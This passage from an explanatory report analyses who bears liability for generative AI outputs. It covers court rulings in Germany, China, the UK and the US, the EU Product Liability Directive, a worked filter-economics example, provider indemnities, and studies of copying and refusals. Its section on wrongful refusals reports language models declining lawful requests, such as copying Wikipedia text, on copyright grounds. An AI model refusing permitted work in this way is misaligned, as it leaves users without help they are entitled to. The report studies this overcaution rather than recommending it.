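The first two could plausibly reduce infringement. A label would not make a picture of Ultraman less infringing, though it might help the copyright owner find its source. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

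The second case concerned a platform where users could train and share *LoRA models*, small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw a particular subject. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained add-ons on them. Feng reports that the platform's base model could not draw a specific Ultraman from the character's name alone, but could draw one consistently with an add-on.

The Hangzhou courts held the platform liable for contributing to users' infringement, rather than for infringing directly, because users had chosen the character and supplied the pictures. Under China's Civil Code, an online service can share liability if it knows or should know that a user is infringing and fails to take necessary measures. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling in December 2024, with an award of 30,000 yuan, or about $4,100.

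The platform could be liable even though the copyright owner had not sent it a notice. Feng explains that the court applied a higher standard of care because other users could keep using a shared add-on to make more infringing pictures. The add-on also made the results more predictable, so the platform was better able to identify the problem and intervene.

An American court would probably decide the Hangzhou case differently, because after *Cox* a copyright owner must show more than that the platform should have noticed an infringing add-on. The owner could still sue the users who trained the add-ons, but they would usually be harder to find than the platform.

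The Guangzhou ruling also extends direct liability further than the Munich one. The Munich court relied heavily on OpenAI's choice of training data, while the Guangzhou court held a deployer directly liable even though it had not chosen the training data. If German courts follow the Munich reasoning closely, a similar deployer might have a better defense in Germany.

### Software under the EU Product Liability Directive

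The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers physical injuries and some other harms but does little for copyright owners or people whom a chatbot has defamed. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American cases such as *Garcia* still dispute whether AI software is one. EU countries must apply the new rules to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products, though a substantial software update may bring one under the new rules.

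Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for defects in the software.

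Feng points out that the Directive does not cover harm to reputation or intellectual property, and argues that an AI system's outputs are not themselves products. A provider could also cite the 2021 *Krone* case. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

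A chatbot's provider would have more difficulty with this defense because a chatbot is software that generates advice, while the newspaper was a physical object that carried it. A court could accept that an answer is not a product and still find the software unsafe because it gives dangerous answers. It remains uncertain how far the Directive supports this reasoning.

The Directive also limits a provider's ability to blame its users. Under California law, Ana's share of the fault in the earlier cleaning products example reduced what the provider owed her injured roommate for pain. Under the Directive, if the chatbot was defective, Ana's carelessness would not reduce the provider's liability to her roommate. But it could reduce Ana's own compensation if she were injured.

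The EU had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault and causation when an AI system's output causes harm. The European Commission withdrew that proposal, so responsibility for defamatory answers still depends mainly on national law, including the disputed German duty to check.

### The rulings compared

| Court | Underlying act | User's role | Provider's or deployer's role | Duty imposed |
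|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, OpenAI | Lyrics in ChatGPT's answers | Asked for songs by title; not responsible | Directly liable; appeal pending | Keep the nine lyrics out of models and answers |
| Munich, Suno | Original music in generated songs | Supplied lyrics, title and style | Liable; not final in July 2026 | Stop using and reproducing the works without permission |
| Kiel | False report about a company | Only searched the website | Directly responsible, even without notice | Stop publishing the false report |
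| London, copyright | Importing a trained model | Not relevant to the claim | Not liable; appeal pending | None |
| London, trademark | Getty's watermark in pictures | Typed the prompt; not responsible | Liable for some early outputs | No general duty to filter |
| Guangzhou | Pictures of Ultraman | Asked for the character | Directly liable | Block related prompts; provide complaint channels, warnings and labels |
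| Hangzhou | Sharing and using Ultraman add-ons | Supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons | Liable for contributing | Act on infringement it should notice, even without a complaint |

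## What each rule gives providers and users a reason to do

A liability rule decides who pays for past harm and also affects what people do next. A provider that must pay for every infringing picture has reason to run its service differently from one that, as under *Cox*, pays only if it encouraged infringement. Economists worked out much of the theory before generative AI existed, using accidents, accountants and internet providers as examples.

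### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

A common starting point is to place liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Someone who sells Darth Vader T-shirts can avoid infringement at almost no cost by not selling them. Shane, the student who unknowingly posted lyrics resembling "Love Story", could have avoided it only by comparing his lyrics with a huge number of songs. The chatbot's provider could make that comparison much more cheaply with software.

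Liability encourages care only if the liable party expects to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people and companies that are *judgment-proof*, meaning they lack the money to pay everything they legally owe. A person with $1,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $1,000, and so has too little reason to be careful. An AI start-up is in the same position if it could owe more in damages than it owns.

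When wrongdoers don't respond to liability, the law can instead hold liable someone who can stop them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term *gatekeeper liability* for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant, for example, can refuse to approve a client's false accounts. A company that hosts a model is a gatekeeper because it can refuse a prompt. The developer of an open-weight model stops being one when it releases the model.

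In *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, Landes and Lichtman (2003) asked whether a company that makes photocopiers should compensate authors for unauthorized copies made on its machines. A photocopier maker cannot see what its customers copy, so if it were liable it would probably raise the price of every machine. A hosting provider, besides raising prices, can change which requests it serves. In *Grokster*, ten signers including Arrow, Ayres, Landes, Lichtman and Shavell brought this kind of economics to the Supreme Court in a brief on innovation and deterrence.

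### Why a liable intermediary blocks too much

Economists have often preferred strict liability because a company that pays for all the harm will compare that cost with the cost of prevention, and a court needs to measure only the harm. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, argued that this reasoning fails for intermediaries because they do not receive the full value of the activity they police.

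In April 2000, the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using Napster on its network, and Yale promptly blocked Napster. The block cut off any students who were using Napster lawfully, but Yale lost no income.

Hamdani illustrated the problem with a website that displays photographs. Each is worth 200 to the site's owner, and one in ten is an infringing copy that causes 1,000 in harm. Two filters are available at the same cost. One catches half the infringing photographs and makes no mistakes. The other catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. An owner who is liable for infringement would choose the first, which leaves a net value of 120 per photograph instead of 110. If a web host that earns a flat fee were liable instead, it would choose the second, because its expected costs would be 60 instead of 70 and it would lose nothing when lawful photographs are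 removed.

Hamdani treated users as the wrongdoers and internet companies as third parties. An AI provider may itself be the direct infringer, as the Munich court held in the case of OpenAI. But a provider has too little reason to avoid blocking lawful requests if users receive most of the benefit from them, whether its liability is direct or vicarious.

### An invented example with two filters

In this invented example, an image service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 each cause $100 of harm to someone else. The other 990,000 are lawful and worth $5 each. The provider earns $0.50 from every request it serves, harmful or not, and the $5 includes those earnings. The provider can buy one of two filters for $50,000. Filter A stops 80% of the harm and blocks 2% of lawful requests. Filter B stops 95% of the harm and blocks 15% of lawful requests.

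| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that still occurs | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of lawful requests blocked | $0 | $99,000 | $742,500 |
| Price of the filter | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total cost to everyone** | **$1,000,000** | **$349,000** | **$842,500** |
| Provider's revenue | $500,000 | $486,100 | $421,000 |

Filter A prevents $800,000 of harm at a cost of $149,000, including the value of the lawful requests it blocks. Switching from Filter A to Filter B prevents another $150,000 of harm but eliminates $643,500 of value from lawful use. The provider bears little of that loss because its revenue falls by only about $65,000.

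The example leaves out any benefit that users get from harmful requests and assumes that the provider's price stays the same. It also assumes that a liable provider pays exactly the amount of the harm.

### What the provider chooses under each rule

The next table shows what the provider keeps after paying for the filter and any damages.

| Rule | No filter | Filter A | Filter B | Best choice for the provider |
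|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users are liable | $500,000 | $436,100 | $371,000 | No filter |
| Strict provider liability | −$500,000 | $236,100 | $321,000 | Filter B |
| Negligence, with A as due care | −$500,000 | $436,100 | $371,000 | Filter A |
| Liability for known harm, if filter records prove knowledge | $500,000 | $236,100 | $321,000 | No filter |
| The *Cox* rule, without inducement or tailoring | $500,000 | $436,100 | $371,000 | No filter |

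**Only users are liable.** The provider has no legal reason to filter. Filter A would cost it $63,900 in lost fees and the purchase price, and would save it nothing in damages.

Under strict liability, the provider chooses B because, compared with A, it saves $150,000 in damages and loses only $65,100 in revenue. B overblocks, but it is still better than no filter if nothing else would stop the harm, since the total cost to everyone is $842,500 instead of $1,000,000. If B blocked more than about 18% of lawful requests, no filter would be better, but the provider would still choose B.

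Strict liability can also discourage a provider from correcting its filter's mistakes. Suppose human reviewers could accurately check every request that B flags, at $1 per request. Reviewing all 158,000 flagged requests would cost $158,000 and recover $742,500 in value from lawful requests. But the provider would gain only $74,250 in fees, so it would not hire the reviewers.

Under **negligence**, a provider that uses A pays no damages if a court treats A as due care, and switching to B would only reduce its revenue. Keeping A gives the best result in the example, though victims must bear the remaining $200,000 of harm or collect it from users.

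But the court has to know roughly how both filters perform and how much the blocked requests are worth, and a provider may not be able to predict what the court will decide. If the provider sees more than about a one-in-three chance that a court will find A inadequate and make it pay for the remaining harm, it will choose B to be safe. Hamdani expected uncertainty to make companies too cautious for this reason, especially while technology was changing quickly and courts had not settled on a standard.

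**Liability for known harm.** A provider that does not look for harmful requests pays nothing under this rule. The table shows the worst case for a provider that does look, in which its records prove that it knew about every harmful request the filter missed. A milder version of this risk is plausible because the *Concord* ruling accepted Anthropic's filters as possible evidence of knowledge. Even if records never counted as proof of knowledge, the provider would save $63,900 by not buying A.

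Hamdani gives the example of eBay, which in 1999 avoided screening auctions before they appeared on its site because it did not want to acquire knowledge. But a knowledge rule has the advantage that a company with no duty to search has little reason to remove things merely because they look suspicious. Hamdani would therefore keep the rule but add a legal duty to do a set amount of monitoring, so that a company could not benefit from ignorance.

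**The *Cox* rule.** The provider has a strong reason not to encourage infringement. Suppose advertisements with film characters would bring in $50,000 but might make it liable for the full $1,000,000 of harm. It should drop the advertisements if the chance of liability is above 5%. But it has little reason to buy a filter, because failing to stop infringement is not inducement.

A filter might still help such a provider show that it did not intend infringement, or reduce what it owes if a court finds it directly or vicariously liable. Filter A is worth its price if the provider thinks it has at least an 8% chance of having to pay for the harm under one of those theories. Above about 43%, the provider would choose filter B instead. *Cox* therefore weakens the incentive to filter, especially for companies that are confident of winning on direct and vicarious liability.

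### Smaller penalties and flat subscriptions

An 8% chance of paying $100 costs the provider the same, on average, as paying $8 for certain. A court or legislature could therefore get the provider in the example to choose A by making it strictly liable for a smaller amount, between about $8 and $43 per harmful request.

Hamdani concluded that reduced penalties would work only if an intermediary lost income with each item it removed, as an auction site that takes a commission does. The image service meets this condition because it earns $0.50 per request. If it charged a flat subscription instead, and refusing requests did not make anyone cancel, filters A and B would cost it the same. B would always leave it paying less in damages, so it would not choose A at any penalty. It would buy B if the penalty was above about $5.26 per harmful request and no filter if it was lower.

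Vicarious copyright liability gives providers a reason to charge flat subscription fees, because direct profit from infringement is harder to prove when fees are flat. But a provider with subscriptions has more reason to overblock if it is held liable anyway. Hamdani noticed an early form of this conflict among internet companies. A company that shared in its customers' profits would care more about their lawful material but would also risk vicarious liability.

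*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) cites a recent model by Xinyu Hua and Spier in which a platform's pricing structure is a key factor in whether strict liability or negligence gives it better incentives. It also cites a model by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang that includes the cost of investigating content a platform might wrongly remove or keep, which the human reviewers in the example illustrate.

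Competition could reduce overblocking, because subscribers who keep getting refusals may leave. If each wrongly refused request cost the image service at least $1.16 in future income, instead of $0.50, it would choose A even under strict liability. It would not have to bear the full $5 loss to make that choice.

But subscribers have to notice the difference. A person who is refused a picture of a cartoon villain can try another service, but may not know whether its filter is any better. Hamdani adds that a company's promise to filter lightly is hard to verify, and that a reputation for light filtering might attract infringers and increase the company's legal risk. Customers also choose services for other reasons, such as price and quality. The hundreds of thousands of users in the example could not easily negotiate a payment for switching from B to A, even though they would gain about $579,000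 and the provider would lose only $84,900.

Copyright's statutory damages move the penalty the opposite way from Hamdani's proposal. Suppose each harmful request infringed a different work and a court awarded the ordinary minimum of $750 per work. Even with B, the service would owe $375,000 for the 500 requests that got through and lose $4,000 overall. It would have to raise its price, filter more or close. The damages would be much lower if most of those requests copied a few famous characters, because courts award them per work.

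### Users who are hard to catch or cannot pay

In the example so far, users make the same requests regardless of their own liability. Suppose instead that a harmful request is worth $20 to the user. A user who thinks only about money will make the request if their expected payment is less than $20.

| Chance of being caught | Damages | What the user can pay | Expected payment | Does liability deter the user? |
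|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $100 or more | $100 | Yes |
| 10% | $100 | $100 or more | $10 | No |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 or more | $100 | Yes |
| 10% | $1,000 | $150 | $15 | No |

Economists had often treated users who escape detection and users who can't pay as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, proposed separating them. As the table shows, the distinction is useful because larger damages can make up for a low chance of being caught but have no effect on someone who has already run out of money.

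When users are undeterred because they are rarely caught, the provider could keep records to help identify them. If the records raised the chance of catching a user from 10% to 30%, the expected payment would rise to $30 without any increase in damages, and a user with enough money to pay would stop. Unlike a filter, the records would not block any lawful requests, although they would reduce privacy. But a knowledge rule discourages providers from keeping such records if a court might use them to prove what the provider knew.

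Records do little to deter users who can't pay damages. Closing their accounts may work better, at least if they can't open new ones. Criminal penalties, such as those in the Take It Down Act, can also deter these users.

A filter becomes less valuable as user liability deters more harmful requests. If liability deterred more than about 81% of them, the remaining harm would be too small to justify even filter A, and the provider should have no duty to buy it.

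The same threshold applies if blocked users switch to another model, such as an open-weight one. In the example, Filter A is worth its cost unless more than about 81% of the harm it blocks would happen anyway. The provider would benefit from the filter either way, since it would not be liable for what those users did with another company's model.

### The case for leaving liability with users

User liability can discourage people with unlawful purposes while letting others continue, because users know what their pictures are for and a filter can only infer it. It also lets the provider offer a general tool without raising prices or refusing requests because of other people's misconduct.

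Making only the provider liable would also remove a reason for users to be careful. In the example, a user who could never be sued could gain $20 from a harmful request without risking a loss. Users could then try to get past the provider's filter as many times as they liked.

This argument is strong when the user is a business that sells T-shirts, because the business has an address and some money, knows which character it asked for, and can easily choose not to sell the result. It is much weaker when an anonymous person uses a chatbot to defraud a retiree, or when a teenager makes a sexual image of a classmate. Those users are also wrongdoers, but suing them may not prevent the harm or compensate the victim.

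User liability also works poorly for Shane, because he did not know he was doing anything wrong. Suppose a song lyric is worth $5 to a user and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an innocent infringement. If the award is $200, the expected cost is 20 cents, and the user will probably go ahead. If the award is $30,000, the expected cost is $30, and a well-informed user would stop asking for lyrics, even though nearly all such requests are lawful. User liability, like a filter, can therefore discourage lawful requests.

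Spier and Van Loo make a broader case against shielding platforms from liability. Many of the people who misuse platforms are judgment-proof, and their victims are often outsiders whose business the platform doesn't need. A platform may even profit from the misuse because it earns money from users' activity. Automated monitoring has also made prevention more practical than it was when Congress passed section 230. Spier and Van Loo write mainly about platforms that carry other people's content, but companies that host AI models have at least as much ability to intervene.

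The usual objection is that liability would discourage innovation. Spier and Van Loo observe that economists have given this concern little attention in their formal models, even though it has influenced lawmakers more than any other economic argument. They cite a 2017 study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that high liability could increase demand for new technology because doctors adopted it to protect themselves. On average, this effect outweighed the discouragement to innovation. Something similar could happen with AI filters if liable providers wanted better ones. But the study does not show that this would happen with the models themselves, and a small company might leave the market before a good filter was available.

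The law can hold both the user and the provider liable. Victims can then be paid even when the user has no money, and a user who does have money still has reason to be careful, since the provider can seek repayment. This would not cure overblocking, because strict liability would still lead the provider to choose B if it expected most of its users to be unable to repay it. Keeping users liable and holding the provider to a negligence standard would give each a reason to take the precautions it can take cheaply.

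When a deployer stands between the user and the provider, the law also has to divide responsibility between the two companies. Kretschmer and colleagues suggest basing the division on how often a system is deployed and on the source of the harm, including the system's data and retraining. They point out that a company might not retrain a model when the cost exceeds its own benefit, even if retraining would be worthwhile for society. The same gap between private and social benefit affects filters. The T-shirt shop can add its own checks, but it usually can't remove the model's ability to draw Darth Vader.

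### Judging providers by reasonable alternative designs

Under a negligence rule, courts must decide how much care is enough. Menell and Nimmer proposed borrowing the *reasonable alternative design* test from product liability. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible when the defendant made its product, and whether the reduction in harm would have outweighed any loss in usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won the Betamax case, because the feasible changes would have hurt lawful users and done little for copyright owners.

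For a hosted AI service, the test could cover the provider's practices as well as its software, since both can change after release. A court might consider whether the provider used hostile prompts to find weaknesses in its model, filtered requests and outputs, cut off repeat infringers, and let outside researchers test the model.

The test gives the right result in the example. A provider with no filter would be liable because A was available and would have prevented $800,000 of harm for $149,000. A provider that used A would not be liable for rejecting B. The test also removes most of the incentive to avoid looking for harm, because a provider could not defend itself by saying it had no records of harm that a reasonable filter would have caught.

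The result is less clear when the alternatives are close. Suppose a plaintiff proposes filter C, which costs $90,000, stops 90% of harm and blocks 3% of lawful requests. C prevents $100,000 more harm than A at an additional cost of $89,500, so the test would require it. If C blocked 3.5% of lawful requests, the additional cost would be $114,250, and the test would not. A judge or jury could easily get this wrong, because they would have to measure a difference of half a percentage point, probably from competing experts' tests, and also decide what a refused parody is worth.

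Timing also makes the test hard to apply, because Filter C might appear a month after a provider released its service. The test is supposed to judge a design by what was feasible at the time, but AI methods change quickly and companies keep much of their work secret. A provider can also add a filter to a hosted service after release, so a court would have to decide how soon it should have done so. For an open-weight model, the relevant design choices come before release. Requiring every developer to keep control of its model would effectively ban open weights, so a court would have to take into account the lawful uses this would prevent.

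The test might even discourage providers from researching filters, since inventing a good filter could make it compulsory. This matters less if universities and independent companies can develop filters, because a plaintiff could then point to their work.

Under *Cox*, courts cannot impose contributory copyright liability based on this test alone, because choosing a worse design is not inducement. Congress could adopt the test by statute and perhaps also protect providers that pass it from vicarious liability. With that protection, a provider would have less reason to avoid an ongoing relationship with its users. Such a relationship gives the provider the control that a vicarious claim requires, but it also lets the provider update filters and close accounts.

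### Reasons to filter without liability

Even a provider that no one could sue might buy filter A. The filter costs the image service $63,900, so it would pay for itself if it prevented a scandal that would cost the service more than that in lost business. Business customers may not want a tool that produces a competitor's mascot or an insulting picture of an employee. A company may also filter to obtain a license from a film studio, to satisfy a regulator, or because its managers think some requests are wrong to fulfill.

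These reasons are strongest when the harm affects someone whose business the provider wants. A parent who pays for a chatbot may cancel after it gives a child dangerous advice. With copyright infringement, however, the user often likes the result and the person harmed is not a customer. A provider that blocked requests for Darth Vader might lose subscribers to one that allowed them.

Publicity can also discourage overblocking. Hamdani reports that once the press became interested in the dispute over Napster, universities began refusing the music industry's requests to block it, citing concerns about censorship and academic freedom. News coverage will partly determine whether a provider worries more about complaints over harmful pictures or complaints over refusals.

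Victims could also pay for prevention. In the example, they would gain $800,000 if the provider bought A, so they could pay its $63,900 cost and still come out well ahead. A large film studio might be able to make such a deal for its own characters, but thousands of illustrators would find it much harder, because each could wait for the others to pay and many would not know that the service was copying them.

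## How providers and users have responded in practice

AI companies publish their contracts, so anyone can see how they try to divide liability with their customers. Their filters are harder to study from the outside, and it is harder still to find out whether a liability rule caused a company to build one. Research on takedown notices and music file-sharing gives some idea of how intermediaries and users respond to legal threats, but all of it predates generative AI.

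### Terms of use and indemnities

Shane, the student with the love song, probably had an ordinary chatbot account. If it was with OpenAI, the company's *Terms of Use* (2026) made him responsible for his prompts and the answers, including making sure that neither broke the law, and he used the lyrics at his "sole risk". If he lost money and blamed OpenAI, the terms would limit his claim to the greater of $100 or what he had paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows.

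Under these terms, OpenAI asks businesses, but not individuals, for an *indemnity*, a promise to cover its losses from a claim. A T-shirt seller who makes designs on an ordinary ChatGPT account therefore agrees to pay OpenAI's costs, including legal fees, if a film studio sues OpenAI over the designs. An archived version of Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* asked every user for an indemnity.

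In the other direction, providers often indemnify customers on business plans. The law firm Proskauer reported that by the end of 2023 Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had offered to protect customers against intellectual property claims over outputs, though generally not those using free versions. The next table compares three of these offers, using OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the "Customer Copyright Commitment" in Microsoft's product terms, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

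| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers who use its models through its API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | Volume-licensing customers of covered products | Business customers, for paid use |
| Filters | Customer must use the relevant filters and safety features | Customer must not disable or evade filters; adjustable products need extra measures | No specific filter, but use must follow Anthropic's policies |
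| Infringement the customer knew or should have known about | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Altered outputs | Excluded | Excluded only if the customer should know the change is likely to infringe | Excluded if the claim arises from the change |
| Trademark claims over commercial use | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Free or trial use | Consumer accounts and beta services not covered | Not covered without a licensing agreement | Not covered |

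The row on altered outputs shows that OpenAI excludes any output that was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products from elsewhere. Read literally, this could remove protection from the T-shirt shop in the earlier example because it cropped a picture and printed it on another company's shirt, even if the studio would have sued over the original picture. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only if the change caused the claim.

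OpenAI's indemnity also excludes infringement that the customer's own users knew about. If the shop built its website on OpenAI's model and a visitor typed "Darth Vader", the shop could lose its indemnity because of what the visitor knew. The indemnity therefore helps a deployer most when the model copies something that nobody requested, as happened to Shane, and helps little when users infringe on purpose.

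This division roughly puts each risk on the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. The contracts also keep a version of the knowledge test that *Cox* removed from contributory liability. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces a Google clause, possibly outdated, that does not cover output the customer keeps using after the copyright owner complains. Under such a clause, a customer that ignores a complaint could have to pay for its own defense.

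### Filters that customers must leave on

Microsoft has the most detailed conditions. They apply to products whose safety settings the customer can change, such as the service through which developers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. A version of Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* that may predate a March 2026 update lists these conditions for developers on that service:

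- The standing instructions to the model must tell it to avoid copyright infringement.
- The developer must test its product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone sues.
- A product for open-ended writing must have a filter that blocks protected text.
- A product that writes code must have a filter that either blocks protected code or labels it with its license, which the customer must then follow.

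The list adds no filter requirement for image generation, even though film studios have sued over images. Microsoft also allows some products to show text before the filter finishes checking it. The indemnity does not cover text that the filter later flags.

These conditions work somewhat like a negligence rule, but Microsoft writes the standard, and a customer who falls short loses its protection instead of paying damages. Developers have more certainty than they would in court because they can read the conditions in advance and usually get six months to comply with a new one. But Microsoft, like the image service in the earlier filter example, does not bear all the losses from blocking lawful requests.

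A developer can also lose coverage by using an outside model. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft does not cover customers for the output of outside models they connect to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, unless the model runs on Microsoft's own OpenAI service with the required measures.

OpenAI's terms put more of the responsibility on users when they use agents. Users are responsible for what its agentic features do, including any purchases, and for supervising them as the task requires. If Ben, the café owner, had used one of these features to find cup suppliers, OpenAI could cite this clause against him, even though he never told the agent to copy a directory.

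### Why the contract does not bind the victim

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Disney, as the owner of Darth Vader, is not a party to OpenAI's terms with a T-shirt shop, so a clause in those terms cannot stop Disney from suing either of them. The clause also does not determine who made the copy. A court would decide that under copyright law, as the Munich court did when it held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

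Suppose a court held a shop and a provider jointly liable to Disney for $30,000. Disney could collect all of it from the provider. The contract between the shop and the provider would affect only how they divided the loss afterward. If the shop had promised to indemnify the provider, the provider could demand the $30,000 back, but it would recover nothing if the shop had closed.

Contracts that shift liability to users work best against customers who can pay, but those customers are also the most able to negotiate better terms. A broad indemnity from them may weaken the provider's incentive to take care, because someone else pays for its model's mistakes. An indemnity from the provider can lead customers to stop checking what they publish, though the exclusions for known infringement reduce that risk.

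It is hard to tell whether liability caused any of this. The indemnities appeared while copyright suits were multiplying, but business customers were also choosing among competing AI products and wanted reassurance. All three companies still offered them in the second half of 2026, after *Cox* had reduced their exposure to contributory claims. That could mean contributory liability was never their main concern, or that indemnities help sell software. The companies do not appear to publish how often they have paid a claim, so the cost of the indemnities is also unclear.

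### How often image models produce protected characters

The most useful recent test of image filters comes from Sony AI, whose parent company owns many films, games and songs. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas et al., 2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026 with the same 1,809 prompts about 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. For each prompt, the researchers recorded whether the service refused and, if it did not, whether another AI model recognized protected material in the picture.

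All 11 proprietary models refused some prompts, at rates ranging from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for one of Amazon's. The three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused none. Most of the 14 models produced recognizable material for 30% to 45% of the prompts. The three that refused most often, two from Amazon and one from Runway, produced it least often.

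These figures do not mean that a third of all AI pictures infringe copyright. The test used only prompts written to evoke a protected subject, while most people ask for other things. It also counted celebrities' faces and company logos, which raise different legal issues. The model that judged the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time in a separate check, and it tended to flag protected material that was not there.

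The range of refusal rates is more informative, because the law alone can't easily explain it. Most of these companies do business in the United States, where they face much the same copyright rules. Stability AI refused the least even though Getty had already sued it in London. Models from the same company tended to have similar refusal rates, which suggests that company policy matters a good deal.

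Refusals were most common for superheroes and villains and, on average, least common for logos. Companies may have blocked superheroes because of the film studios' lawsuits, because superheroes are easy to list, or because a studio asked. The test took place only in the month the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, so it cannot show whether companies filtered more or less afterward. Repeating it with the same prompts would help, although the models will have changed.

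Fame protected characters less than the filter lists discussed earlier might suggest. The services refused prompts about well-known subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less-known ones, but the models produced recognizable versions of the well-known subjects 1.7 times as often, probably because famous characters appear in more of the training data.

### How often chatbots copy text

Estimates for text differ greatly, mainly because researchers and lawyers count different things. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much of the text in models' answers to ordinary requests consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word on the internet. The share ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini to more than 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Fifty characters is less than a line of print,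 so many of these passages may have been stock phrases that nobody owns.

OpenAI reported a far lower figure in an October 2026 brief against the news publishers. Its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about 1 in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Even at that rate, a service with a billion chats a month would produce about 1,200 verbatim outputs a month. OpenAI's count comes from a party to the lawsuit, and it depends on what the expert counted as verbatim and whether a filter was running during the chats.

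In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against text copied from books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the logs record what ordinary users received, the objection that the publishers' lawyers typed the prompts would not apply to them. Comparing them with later logs could also show how much copying the filter stopped, provided the model and its users had not changed too much.

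A large drop would show that the filter worked, but not whether OpenAI built it because of liability or for commercial reasons.

The publishers have also asked the court to punish OpenAI over its records. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search outputs for their articles. If that is true, it would fit the prediction that companies avoid records that could prove knowledge, though a company could also delete logs to save money or protect users' privacy. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026.

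*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle copyrighted material that the user supplies. Each of its 50,000 test cases paired an image of a book excerpt, news article, song lyric or piece of software documentation with a request to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. Eleven of the 12 models had trouble recognizing and respecting copyrighted material, even when the image carried a copyright notice.

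Whether that counts as a failure depends on the user's purpose. Someone who photographs a page of a novel and asks for a translation to read at home may have a good fair use defense. The researchers treated such requests as potentially infringing but said they were not applying a strict legal test. A provider that trained its model to pass the researchers' test would probably refuse many lawful requests. Models the researchers had trained further to respect copyright also tended to reject legitimate tasks.

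### Wrongful refusals

There is much less evidence on how often copyright filters refuse lawful requests. Hoag and colleagues counted refusals but did not try to identify the mistaken ones. *OVERT* (2025) is a set of harmless prompts for testing whether image models refuse too much. It covers subjects such as privacy, self-harm and discrimination, but not copyrighted material.

Two studies of other topics also found language models wrongly refusing requests on copyright grounds. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used multiple-choice questions, some of which required looking up words in a text, to test how well models judge their own certainty. Most of the refusals on the lookup questions came from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They usually refused because they would not reproduce copyrighted text, although a multiple-choice answer would presumably have copied very little. Anthropic's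 models and Google's newer Gemini 3 models almost never refused.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT models to repeat passages from Wikipedia. The models sometimes refused on copyright grounds, although Wikipedia's license allows copying. The researchers were not sure that the models' stated reasons for refusing were the real ones.

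Neither study gives a rate of wrongful copyright refusals for ordinary use. This gap is serious because the choice between the two filters in the earlier example depended on whether a filter blocked 2% or 15% of lawful requests. Providers could measure the rate by having people review a sample of refusals. They have less reason to publish it than to publish results about copying, since a user who is refused a parody of Darth Vader is unlikely to sue.

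### Mistaken takedown notices

Researchers have documented overblocking better under section 512, the copyright safe harbor. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on interviews with online services and copyright owners, and on a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million that a public archive received over six months. Most were automated requests to remove links from Google's search results.

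In about 1 in 25 requests, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, for instance because the notice did not identify the material properly or the use might have been fair. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% were questionable. One person sent more than half of those, but without that person's requests the share was still over a third.

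These are rates of questionable requests, not of wrongful removals, because Google rejects some requests and a badly written notice can still be about a real infringement. The interviews support the concern about overblocking more directly. Some services said they removed material when in doubt because they feared losing the safe harbor, and that users seldom sent the counter-notice that can get material restored.

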